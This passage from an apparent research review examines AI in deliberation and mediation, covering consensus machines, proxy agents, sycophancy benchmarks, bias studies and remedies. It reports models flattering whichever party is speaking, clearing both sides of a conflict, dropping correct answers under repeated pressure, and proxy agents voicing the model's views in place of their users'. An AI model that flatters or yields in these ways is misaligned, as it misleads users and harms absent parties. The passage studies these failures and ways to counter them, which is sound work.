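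Discussions after the chatbot were better argued and more respectful than those after the video (by 0.31 standard deviations) or after writing alone (by 0.27). The whole benefit came from groups whose members disagreed. The chatbot did not make people change their minds more overall, which is some evidence that it wasn't steering them. One weakness is that Gemma 4, the model behind the chatbot, also scored the discussions, although Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages.

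Some organizers are more cautious about live use. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that keeps a person in charge of most AI interventions during a discussion. Its software flags comments that may be toxic, and a human supervisor decides what to do about them.

### When AI agents do the deliberating

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting AI agents take part in people's place. On its public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes. The agent can then join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and sometimes drafts one of its own. The site applies the Schulze method to the rankings to choose the winning statement. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

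Agents' opinions resembled one another more when the agents wrote from their notes alone (average cosine similarity 0.745) than when they had interviewed the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. There were only 33 interview-based opinions, but the pattern suggests that the model's own tendencies were replacing the users' views. An election among such opinions could mostly reflect the model even if the votes were counted fairly.

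Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site revised one. The lack of revisions from the other 83 is poor evidence that they agreed with the opinions their agents submitted.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement. They conclude that statements which represent everyone tend to be vague, and that specific ones lose support. This is plausible, since people can object to a named deadline or budget. But the evidence is weak, because the judges were two language models and they disagreed. One judge found that a draft written to be specific represented the agents better than an ordinary draft in 26 percent of its clear verdicts, and the other did in 87 percent.

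### Is agreement the right goal?

Several philosophers and political scientists object in principle to using a machine to produce agreement. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate, but argues that using it to generate consensus raises problems about what kind of agreement it produces and whom it includes. According to Zaghouani's (2026) summary of the argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Habermas thought people must be open to agreeing for a real discussion to take place, but did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

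Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* makes the fullest case against the Habermas Machine. It argues that people in a real deliberation answer one another's arguments and may change what they want, whereas the machine's users only write and vote, alone. DeepMind's team also controlled the agenda, because a model generated the questions from the team's examples and the team removed those it thought might provoke offensive comments. The procedure also cannot end with a finding that people's positions are irreconcilable. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) extends the criticism to the wider hope that technology can fix democracy.

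In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues reply that "common ground" doesn't have to mean consensus. It can be a set of points that people accept for the sake of the discussion, or a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. The statement is a proposal that people can criticize or reject before anyone makes a decision. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

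The reply is right that a clear account of a disagreement would be useful to a council or a parliament, and that organizers can choose their own questions. But DeepMind trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, and the election always produces a winner, even if every member would rather have no joint statement. Organizers could fix this by adding "no joint statement" to the ballot.

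The objection about missing discussion is harder to answer because DeepMind's comparison group read one another's opinions but didn't discuss them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the machine reduces division more than a good conversation would. Some newer designs combine a model with human discussion. In *Beyond Moderation*, the model drafts statements for a vote between rounds of discussion and suggests what to talk about next. *Consensus or Diversity?* compares two models in Dutch discussions of climate policy, one that looks for common ground and one that brings in missing perspectives.

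Zaghouani proposes that each statement include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, that participants be able to trace each clause to the opinions behind it and challenge it, and that people approve the final text. These proposals are untested, but the line about unresolved conflicts would take almost no effort to add.

### From a public question to a private dispute

Some of these methods could also help two parties in a dispute. A model could draft a dozen possible settlements for the contractor and the client, predict how each would rank them, and revise the best one using objections that each side gives in private. Questions that make each side think about the other's reasons could also be useful before a joint session, since they helped most in groups that disagreed. The model would have to avoid flattery, because students who used Bergen and Kraus's agreeable AI to prepare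 for a roommate dispute cared slightly more about the disputed issues afterward.

The election does not carry over to a dispute between two people, because two people who disagree can't form a majority. Suppose the software runs one on the contractor and client's five deals from earlier. The trade worth 70 points to each side beats the even split by 2 to 0, so voting can eliminate a deal that is worse for both. But the trade ties 1 to 1 with the deal in which the client pays four-fifths of the bill and keeps the review. It also ties with the deal in which the client pays in full, takes down the review and gets nothing. No deal beats any of these three, so the outcome depends on how the software breaks ties, and it could favor one side even if it counts every vote correctly. Each party therefore needs a veto. The client would veto the deal worth nothing to them, since going to court is worth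 56 points.

A side's influence on the statement should not depend on how many people it has. If forty tenants are in a dispute with one landlord, a statement that gives the landlord one forty-first of the weight is no use as a settlement, and neither side's legal rights depend on its size.

Parties to a settlement also have more reason to hide what they would accept than people endorsing a paragraph about the voting age, because signing can cost them thousands of dollars. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They mention negotiations between countries as a speculative use, and suggest leaving the details of high-stakes agreements to existing methods.

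A compromise can be dangerous when someone's safety is at risk. In the 2024 experiments, 96 percent of the group statements fell between the members' opinions, and the machine did not check facts. If one parent wants unsupervised weekends with a child and the other says that the first parent is violent, somebody has to find out whether that is true before anyone drafts a compromise schedule.

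## Sycophancy toward the party who is speaking

The AI that Bergen and Kraus built to prepare students for a roommate dispute agreed with the students too readily. Most language models have some tendency to agree with or flatter the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. In an ordinary chatbot, sycophancy mostly harms the user, but in a mediator it also harms the other party.

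### Why models learn to agree

Late in training, developers usually collect judgments about which of two answers is better and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. People tend to like answers that take their side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality than a franker model's, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. Training on ratings like these rewards agreement even if nobody intends it.

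Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found signs of this in open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. He asked whether Luna was the better name for a cat, then asked again after saying he had settled on Luna. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, announcing the choice raised agreement by 19 points before training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and by 42 points after it.

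Making a model warmer has a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 conversations with people to be warmer without changing their content, then trained five models on them. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were 7 percentage points higher on average than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 12 when the user expressed sadness. Anger made no significant difference. They also trained two models on cold, curt versions of the same replies, and these did about as well as the originals or better, so the training process itself did not cause the extra errors.

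These were quiz questions, not disputes, but the result raises a problem for mediation. Parents in the Maryland custody study got on better months later when their mediator had reflected back what they felt, so a developer might reasonably train a model to do the same. A mediator can reflect a feeling without endorsing a claim, for example by telling the contractor "you feel cheated" without saying that the client cheated. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary training for warmth blurs this distinction.

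A caucus makes the problem worse because the model has only one account of the dispute, from the person it is trained to please, and nobody else is there to object. It might tell the contractor that withholding payment was unfair, and an hour later tell the client that no one should have to pay for poor work. Each would then return to the joint session expecting more than before, without knowing what the model had told the other.

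### Clearing both sides of the same conflict

The most relevant test for a mediator measures moral sycophancy, which means telling each side of a conflict that it is not at fault when the two sides ask separately. The test is part of ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Myra Cheng and colleagues that uses posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. ELEPHANT takes posts whose writers were judged not to be in the wrong and pairs each one with a version told from the other person's side. A model fails if it says the narrator is not at fault in both versions.

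*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) ran 1,000 of these pairs on four models in spring 2026. It tested each model through the API, which programmers use to build a model into their own software, and three times through its developer's consumer app.

| Model | Cleared both sides, developer access | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
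| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models were roughly twice as sycophantic in the app as through developer access. Klem and Peters suspect that companies add instructions to their apps to make them friendlier, but they could not see those instructions or test the idea. For DeepSeek, they suggest that a Chinese emphasis on social harmony may favor consistent judgments, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same company's model did far worse through developer access. Random variation doesn't explain the gap either. With the randomness setting at zero, DeepSeek cleared both sides even more often through developer access (88.9 percent), and its three app runs all came out near 43 percent. The gaps are large enough that an auditor would have to test the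 finished mediation service and not just the model inside it.

### How far to trust that measure

The models had to answer "at fault" or "not at fault", but readers on the forum can also say that everyone was at fault or that no one was. If neither person did anything wrong, clearing both is correct. With only these two options, a model that always answered "not at fault" would fail every pair, even if it didn't favor the person asking. Some of DeepSeek's 82.3 percent could come from this habit. A model that always blamed the teller would be a terrible mediator but would still get a perfect score.

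The second account is also a rewrite, not the other person's own words. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, the outing is "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A model could reasonably judge the two stories differently because they contain different excuses.

The readers who voted had seen only the original poster's side, just as a mediator in a caucus hears only one party. Their verdict is therefore a poor guide to who was at fault.

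These are good reasons not to read the percentages as error rates. They matter less for predicting what would happen in mediation, where both parties tell the story in their own favor. A careful mediator who had heard only one side would decline to say who was at fault, but the test did not allow that answer.

Models that can answer freely sometimes give no verdict, but mostly they become more lenient. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran posts from the same forum through four models, including GPT-4.1. On a sample chosen to include every kind of verdict, the models blamed the person telling the story 38.2 percent of the time when they had to pick a label, but 9.2 percent of the time when they got the story with no instructions. They gave no verdict in 21 percent of those free answers to unaltered posts. A forced choice may therefore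 understate how leniently a model treats people in ordinary conversation.

ELEPHANT also measures softer kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's description of a situation without question, but it relies on another model to judge them. In a sample of answers that Klem and Peters checked, the judge flagged 53 percent for accepting the user's description, while two human raters flagged 31 and 36 percent. The moral sycophancy score needs no judge, so it is more reliable despite its flaws.

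### What it does to the person who hears it

Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophancy affects people in conflicts. In the first experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute where forum readers had blamed the person who posted about it. They read an AI response that either endorsed that person's behavior or agreed with the readers. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be sycophantic or not, over eight rounds of live chat. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior.

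| | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The figures compare the sycophantic model with the franker one. Without a group that talked to no AI, the experiments can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people stubborn and how much from frankness making them reconsider. They also measured intentions, not whether participants actually apologized. Even so, a half-point difference after one short chat about a real quarrel is worrying, because a caucus is supposed to help people reconsider.

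One possible reason is that, in the transcripts, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to raise their point of view. If this causes the harm, a mediator could reduce it by asking each party in caucus how the other would describe the events.

### When the model has both accounts

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model still favors the user when it has both sides of the story. They used 60 invented disputes over things like shared fences, loans and child custody. Each prompt contained both accounts in full, one labeled as the user's and one as the other person's, and asked the model whom it sided with. They then swapped the labels without changing the accounts. They also ran every dispute with the accounts in both orders and averaged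 the results.

Christian and Mazor measured how much a model's support for a party changed when that party was labeled as the user. They expressed the change in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. For GPT-4.1, the label raised the model's support for that party by 9.34 logits on average, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. That is enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 against a party into better than 100 to 1 in its favor. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the shift was 16.1 logits. In a minority of disputes, GPT-4.1 leaned against the user.

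In a live chat, one party always speaks last, and a model may favor that party even if the mediation software is well designed and calls neither party "me". In *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, Ben Natan and Tsur (2026) asked four models to settle bets on 100 factual questions. All four favored whichever answer came last, and they agreed with the user most when the user's answer was last. A model that usually steps in right after the contractor's messages may therefore lean toward the contractor's version of events.

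The models erred in different directions, so a party can't assume that a biased model will favor them. When siding with the user meant that a friend lost the bet, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large overcompensated and favored the friend.

### Giving way to objections

Mediation also gives people many chances to object. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared two ways of presenting the same disagreement to eight models. In one, a model answered a multiple-choice question and a user then replied with a full argument for a different answer. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and picked the better one. On average, the models abandoned a correct answer 45 percent of the time after the user's reply and 31 percent in the side-by-side comparison. Only GPT-4o mini did worse with the answers side by side.

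When the user said what the answer should be without giving reasons, the models dropped a correct answer 76 percent of the time. A client who just repeats that the work was never finished could sway such a model more than a contractor who gives reasons to believe it was.

Repetition increases sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, a 2026 study of three small open models, found that several rounds of pressure overturned more correct answers than a single round did. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic behavior persisted in 78.5 percent of cases. Parties can exploit this deliberately, but an upset person who keeps making the same point may have the same effect without meaning to.

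### Splitting the difference when the facts are not equal

A mediator that tries hard not to take sides can make the opposite mistake, false balance, by presenting two claims as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in journalism, attributes false balance to an honest wish to be fair and let the audience decide.

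Suppose the contractor says the client has paid none of a 10,000 bill, but the client has a bank record showing a payment of 4,000. A mediator that treats these accounts as two perspectives and proposes splitting the disputed 4,000 would have the client pay 2,000 twice. It would also reward made-up claims, because if a mediator always splits the difference, anyone can gain by claiming more.

The mediator can ask both parties to look at the bank record together, without announcing a winner. Splitting the difference is still sensible when the evidence is unclear, or when the parties disagree about what they want rather than what happened.

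In a caucus, false balance can also favor whoever is absent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists this as a form of sycophancy, in which a model hedges on a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If the client shares the bank record in private and asks whether it proves the payment, the mediator should say what the record shows, even though the contractor isn't there to respond.

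Cautiously worded answers can also be one-sided. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested how models interpret ambiguous social situations, and 63 of 72 answers used words like "maybe" but were still built entirely around one interpretation.

### Remedies that researchers have measured

Telling the model not to be sycophantic is an unreliable remedy. When Christian and Mazor did this, Qwen remained heavily biased toward the user, while GPT-4.1 swung to favoring the other party by 5.94 logits, a factor of about 380 in the odds. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that such an instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made two Claude models disagree with the user too much.

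Bhalla and Gligorić had more success with a prompt that makes the model consider the opposite assumption. The model reads ten worked examples, then notes what the user seems to believe and considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the reverse, before deciding. They score sycophancy by dividing how often the model takes a position when the user leans toward it by how often it does so when the user leans away, then taking the base-10 logarithm. A score of 0 means the user's leaning has no effect, and 1 means the model takes the position ten times as often when the user leans toward it. On debate questions with strongly worded opinions, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Gemma 3 4B still scored 0.37, and Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected to −0.37. The prompt also reduced sycophancy in most models on posts from the Reddit forum, and in a check on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the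 model still responded to real evidence.

Retelling a story in the third person has less certain benefits. In *What Did They Mean?*, models sided with the narrator in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's much larger test, retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3 percent of verdicts, while trivial edits changed 7.5 percent. But the changes mostly moved blame from one person to both or neither. The models may have become fairer, or they may have slipped into false balance, and there is no way to tell which without a known right answer.

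Hiding who is speaking works better when the model has both accounts. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random labels, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", and gave the disputes to a fresh copy of the model. That copy can't favor the user because the labels don't show which person is the user. They then showed its answer to the original model, which had the version that identified the user. GPT-4.1 followed the blinded answer 79 percent of the time and Qwen 85 percent, which greatly reduced the bias. Both still followed it more often when it favored the user, so using the blinded answer directly would be safer.

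Developers can also reduce sycophancy through training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) showed that extra training on artificial examples made Google's PaLM models less likely to repeat a user's opinion, including when the opinion was plainly wrong. Parikh's results suggest that such improvements can be narrow. Many newer models agree less when a user ends a question with "right?", but across all 106 models he tested, agreement rose by 24 points on average when the user announced a choice. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, agreed 28 points less often with "right?" and 48 points more often with "I've settled on it".

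A mediation service could combine several of these remedies. One copy of the model would talk to each party in caucus and record their account without judging who was right. A second copy, which had never spoken to either party, would receive both accounts under neutral labels, along with any documents, and draft the proposals. Nobody has tested this arrangement with real disputants. It would also be hard to hide each party's role when one account is about unpaid suppliers and the other is about a badly fitted kitchen, though the second copy would have no reason to treat either party as its user.

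## Bias for or against a party

Bias is a difference in treatment that comes from something irrelevant to the dispute. Unlike sycophancy, which favors whoever is talking to the model, it does not depend on who is talking. A model that treats a contractor worse because of a foreign-sounding name, or because the client's account came first, could do so in caucus, in the joint session and in the final proposal.

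### Small claims in Albuquerque

Human mediators are biased too, so a model's bias should be compared with theirs rather than with perfect impartiality. The best-known evidence on human mediators is the MetroCourt study of small-claims cases in Albuquerque, New Mexico, in 1990 and 1991. LaFree and Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, compared 312 cases decided by judges with 154 in which mediation ended in a payment. The mediators were trained volunteers who usually worked in pairs, and their program told them not to give opinions on settlements or on what a court might do.

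The table shows the average share of the claim that each group of claimants recovered. "Anglo" means white and not Hispanic, and most of the minority claimants were Hispanic.

| Claimants | In court | In mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Anglo women | 60.1% | 68.9% |
| Minority women | 65.3% | 45.8% |
| Minority men | 55.3% | 39.8% |

Part of the gap reflects the kinds of cases people brought. Minority claimants were less likely than Anglo men to be collecting commercial debts, where claimants recover more. When LaFree and Rack adjusted for such differences, no significant gap remained in court. In mediation, minority men still recovered 19.7 percentage points less of their claims than Anglo men. Minority women recovered an estimated 14.8 points less, but that difference was not significant.

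The evidence that mediation is more biased than court is weaker. The adjusted gap for minority men was 8 points in court and 19.7 in mediation, a difference within the margin of error.

The gap also varied with the mediators' ethnicity. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants recovered 71.5 percent of their claims and minority claimants 37.4 percent. With two minority mediators, the figures were 60.7 and 49.5 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 16 minority claimants had two minority mediators, so chance could explain some of this variation.

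LaFree and Rack suspect several causes, not all of them the mediators' fault. Respondents conceded less to minority claimants. Minority claimants also settled for something other than money twice as often as Anglo claimants, and tended to be satisfied when they did. But some mediators seem to have treated minority claims as more negotiable. In one vandalism case, although the Anglo respondents had already confessed to most of the damage, the two Anglo mediators called the Hispanic claimant "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the respondents work out what they wanted.

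Results may differ between courts. *Minorities, Mediation and Method* (Bernard, 2008), a four-year study of 125 small-claims mediations involving minorities, suggests that ethnicity may matter less than gender. In Albuquerque, however, Anglo women did about as well in mediation as Anglo men.

### Why good intentions are not enough

Izumi describes watching a mediation in Michigan in which a carpet cleaner was suing a couple of Asian descent for the unpaid half of a $1,000 bill. He said their carpet had not dried because they had shut the basement door. The husband said they had shut it only briefly, while preparing food. The two white mediators agreed between themselves that the couple had failed to keep the door open. They never explored the point in caucus, and ended the session in under an hour. Izumi suspected that race played a part. Colleagues blamed the mediators' poor skills or a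 crowded waiting room, and a single case can't show who was right.

Izumi argues more broadly that people link groups with traits automatically, without noticing. A mediator who sincerely promises to be fair cannot switch off a process they are unaware of. Such associations can easily influence mediation because there are few rules about when to speak or whom to press, and almost any choice can pass as neutral. Izumi cites a study of 15 divorce cases in which mediators steered the talks by giving the parties more chances to discuss the outcome the mediators preferred. The researchers called this "selective facilitation", and a mediator can do it without saying anything one-sided.

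Critics doubt that tests of unconscious associations predict how people behave, so the explanation is less certain than the gap in payments. Izumi (2017) argues in *Implicit Bias and Prejudice in Mediation* that even mediators with egalitarian views must actively work to reduce bias. Hoffman and Winter (2022) review techniques that look promising, such as taking the other person's perspective and learning about people as individuals.

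A language model has a similar problem. Its associations come from its training text, and an instruction to be neutral doesn't remove them.

### Names, credentials and wording

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models short invented cases from ten fields. Each case had two versions that differed in one detail that should not matter. They swapped names or other signs of race, replaced a prestigious source with a less prestigious one, or stated the same fact in positive or negative terms ("95 percent survived" or "5 percent died"). They then counted how often the model's decision changed between versions.

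| Field | Name or race | Authority | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.7% | 22.6% | 20.4% |
| Hiring | 2.7% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Merit of a legal case | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Average of all ten fields | 2.2% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Average without finance | 1.9% | 3.9% | 3.3% |

Decisions also changed about 5 percent of the time when the two versions differed only in punctuation or a synonym. The average for names is below that level of noise, and the averages for authority and wording are barely above it. Finance accounts for most of the excess, and some of the changes there may be reasonable. In one example, a model recommended buying a stock when a leading bank's analyst praised it, but not when a blogger did. The company's figures were the same, but an investor might sensibly give the analyst's opinion more weight.

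The legal row tests the task closest to an evaluative mediator's work, and its results are reassuring. But each figure in it comes from only about 110 comparisons, so the true rates could be 5 percent or more. Invented cases may also be tidier than real ones. When Basu and Chakraborty built 300 cases from real criminal records, GPT-5.2 changed its decision in 10 percent of them, compared with 3.7 percent of the invented cases.

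Much of a mediator's job is restating what people say, so wording matters. If a client has paid 4,000 of a 10,000 bill, "has paid 40 percent" and "still owes 60 percent" are both true, but each makes a different next step seem natural.

Basu and Chakraborty reduced the changes by having the model only extract the facts and leaving the decision to fixed rules in ordinary code. This helped seven of the nine models tested, but GPT-5.2 got worse, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. No fixed rule can decide what two people should settle for, but a mediator could still list the agreed sums, dates and documents before drafting a proposal, and let both parties correct the list.

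### Why studies of names disagree

A larger test supports the low figure for names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

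Other researchers have found bias, sometimes in favor of minorities. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), models were 1 to 3 percentage points more likely to recommend doctors with female, Hispanic, South Asian or Black names than doctors with white male names. This preference never appeared in the models' stated reasons, so a party who asks an AI mediator to explain a proposal may not learn of a similar bias.

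Studies disagree partly because some tests are more obvious than others. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people seeking aid. When the claimants visibly differed only in race or gender, nearly every model gave them equal shares. When their circumstances differed too, the gaps between groups were three to four times larger. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this pattern in their fields. But the parties to a dispute always tell different stories, so results from nearly identical cases are a poor guide to how a model would treat those parties.

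*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) tested requests for health, salary and legal advice and found that the apparent bias toward a group also depended on which cue was meant to identify the group.

Bias may affect sums of money more than yes-or-no decisions, because a slight lean changes a decision only in a close case but can shift any amount. *RupeeBias* (2026) asked nine models for salary estimates, counter-offers and service prices in India's technology sector, and each request stated one fact about the person's identity. When only that fact changed, the answers differed by 20.2 percent on average. This average doesn't show which groups gained, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation between answers. The result deserves a follow-up with real disputes, because a counter-offer is closer to a settlement than a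 hiring decision is.

### Whose account comes first, and how it reads

A model reads text in sequence, so one party's account always comes first, and the order can affect the model's judgment. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four people, the person presented first gained 0.11 places on average. That is about twice the largest effect of race they measured on the same scale, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, coming first helped a doctor as much as charging $11 less per visit.

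The order bias doesn't reliably run in one direction. The models that Ben Natan and Tsur tested on bets favored the answer that came last, so a mediation service can't correct the bias by always letting the weaker party go first. It can instead have the model read the accounts in both orders before drafting a proposal, and treat any disagreement between the two readings as a warning.

How a party writes can also bias a judgment. *Same question, different history* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a preference for longer answers among the known faults of models that grade text. So a client who types two lines on a phone may do worse than a contractor who submits three polished pages, even if the two lines contain the decisive fact.

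Fluency has a more specific mechanism involving perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model given its training. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers to exam questions. Answers with lower perplexity were chosen more often, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 in one model they examined closely, which accounts for only 9 to 16 percent of the variation.

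This may also explain why models tend to prefer their own text, since they assign high probability to their own phrasing. Guey and colleagues guarded against this preference by making sure that no model coded its own answers. In a dispute, a client who drafts a statement with the same model that runs the mediation might gain an advantage over a contractor who writes without help. None of these studies measured how large that advantage would be.

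Dialect and second-language English could have the opposite effect, because they are less like most of the training text. There is little direct evidence of this. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that identity cues in users' writing changed models' medical and legal answers. For legal information, only Qwen3 showed an ethnic bias, giving favorable information more often to Black users and less often to users of mixed ethnicity than to white users. A service could rewrite both accounts in the same plain style before the model compares them, provided each party checks that nothing important has been lost.

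### Two parties, two languages

The language of a question can bias a model toward one side more strongly than any name can. Guey and colleagues asked 11 models, in 12 languages, who deserved credit for 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. The models named the Russian radio pioneer Alexander Popov in 85 percent of answers to questions in Russian, 37 percentage points more often than in other languages. After adjusting for answer length and other factors, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that claimant by 80 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 64 percent.

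The likely reason is that texts in each language mostly contain that nation's version of events. Globally famous figures, such as Alexander Graham Bell, appeared in nearly every answer regardless of language, so the effect mostly concerned less famous claimants. An answer could also name someone without ruling for them, and 95 percent of the answers acknowledged a rival or a dispute.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues, including several territorial disputes. When the countries in a dispute had different languages, the models tended to back the side whose language the question was asked in. In English, all nine backed Greece over Turkey in the Aegean, and seven backed Japan over Russia on the Kuril Islands. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, supported the Chinese government on all five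 questions about China, while most of the others opposed it. Many of the questions asked which side was justified and offered only the two countries as answers, which pushes a model to choose a side when a mediator usually doesn't have to.

In exam grading, by contrast, most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested favored an English answer over one in another language if the question was also in English. If a Turkish exporter and an American buyer each write in their own language, the mediator could therefore favor either, depending on the language of its instructions and on the task.

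Culture may matter even when everyone writes in English. Hale and Gratch warn that models may take an overly Western perspective in cross-cultural disputes. Yun and colleagues found that models' success as mediators varied with who the parties were.

### Neutral in conversation, partial in judgment

A model can sound neutral when asked its opinion and still take sides when comparing two arguments. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions that have no agreed answer, including personal conflicts that had split Reddit readers evenly. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, for their own view, with a neutral answer as one option. Then they asked the models to judge between an argument for each side, with a tie as an option. All five took sides more often when comparing the arguments than when giving their own view.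 When the models scored each argument separately, the results were mixed.

Some of this may be harmless, because the judges were instructed to consider accuracy, relevance and depth, and a model could prefer the better-written argument without favoring its conclusion. Radharapu and colleagues also found that the share of ties depended on which model was judging, and hardly at all on which models argued the case. They take this to mean that models keep a built-in position. But a judge can declare ties at a steady rate without consistently picking the same side.

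The models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The result is still a reason to test a mediator while it is weighing the parties' accounts or drafting terms, because its answer when asked whose side it is on is weak evidence of what it will do during those tasks.

### What carries over to mediation

Little of this evidence comes from mediation. The exceptions are the work on human mediators and the simulations by Yun and colleagues. Those simulations measured how far the parties agreed, not whether the mediator treated them fairly. The other tests of models come from fields such as hiring, lending, medicine, exam grading and questions of fact or politics. Applying them to mediation assumes that a model that is biased in a single verdict is also biased in smaller choices, such as whom to question harder, and this may not be true. Parties can also reject a mediator's biased proposal,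 which job applicants cannot do with a biased hiring decision. However, a model could give even verdicts and still practice selective facilitation, which a test of verdicts would miss.

A model may also be more biased when it has less detail about a party. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found significant effects in 14.7 percent of the combinations it tested. Most concerned social and economic background, particularly when the model knew little about the student. Disputants usually supply plenty of detail, which should leave less room for stereotypes. The risk may be greatest at intake, when the model has only a name and a short complaint.

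These differences also make it hard to say whether models are more biased than people. The gap in Albuquerque reflects both the mediators' bias and how the parties treated each other, whereas most of the model tests isolate the model's bias. A fair comparison would give human mediators and a model the same disputes and change only the parties' identities.

### The same lean in ten thousand disputes

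Suppose 100 human mediators handle 10,000 disputes between buyers and sellers, 100 each. Each mediator's personal lean typically moves settlements by 30 toward one side, but as many favor buyers as sellers. Across all the disputes, the average lean will typically be only about 3, because the average of independent leans shrinks with the square root of the number of mediators (30 / √100).

If one model instead handles all 10,000 disputes and always favors sellers by 10, each buyer faces a smaller bias than with a typical human mediator, but buyers as a group lose 100,000. The same bias affects every dispute, as it would if one person mediated them all.

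Human biases don't all cancel out, however. If a mediator's lean is *μ* + *d*, where *μ* is common to the whole profession and *d* is personal, averaging over many mediators removes *d* but leaves *μ*. The Albuquerque figures suggest that *μ* was not zero for minority claimants. A model with a smaller lean than *μ* would be better for them, even if it repeated that lean in every case.

Switching to another company's model may not help a party who suspects bias. On at least 8 of Alali and colleagues' 24 issues, all nine models leaned the same way. On some of these issues, such as equal rights for women, their agreement doesn't suggest a mistake. But models that learn from similar text can share mistakes, so a second opinion from one of them is less useful than one from an independent person.

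A model's consistent bias is at least easier to find and correct than the biases of individual human mediators. The 129 volunteers in Albuquerque handled about four of the study's cases each, far too few to show whether any of them was biased. A developer can test one model on thousands of disputes and, if it is biased, correct it for all users. But a careless update can also introduce a new bias into all of the model's disputes at once.

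## How parties, or the mediator's owner, can manipulate the outcome

Sycophancy and bias can skew a mediator without anyone intending it, but people in a dispute have money or pride at stake, and some will try to skew it on purpose. A party can lie about what it wants, use arguments that sway a model regardless of their merit, or try to learn what the other side said in caucus. The company that runs the mediator can also steer both parties toward the result it prefers.

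### Lying about what matters to you

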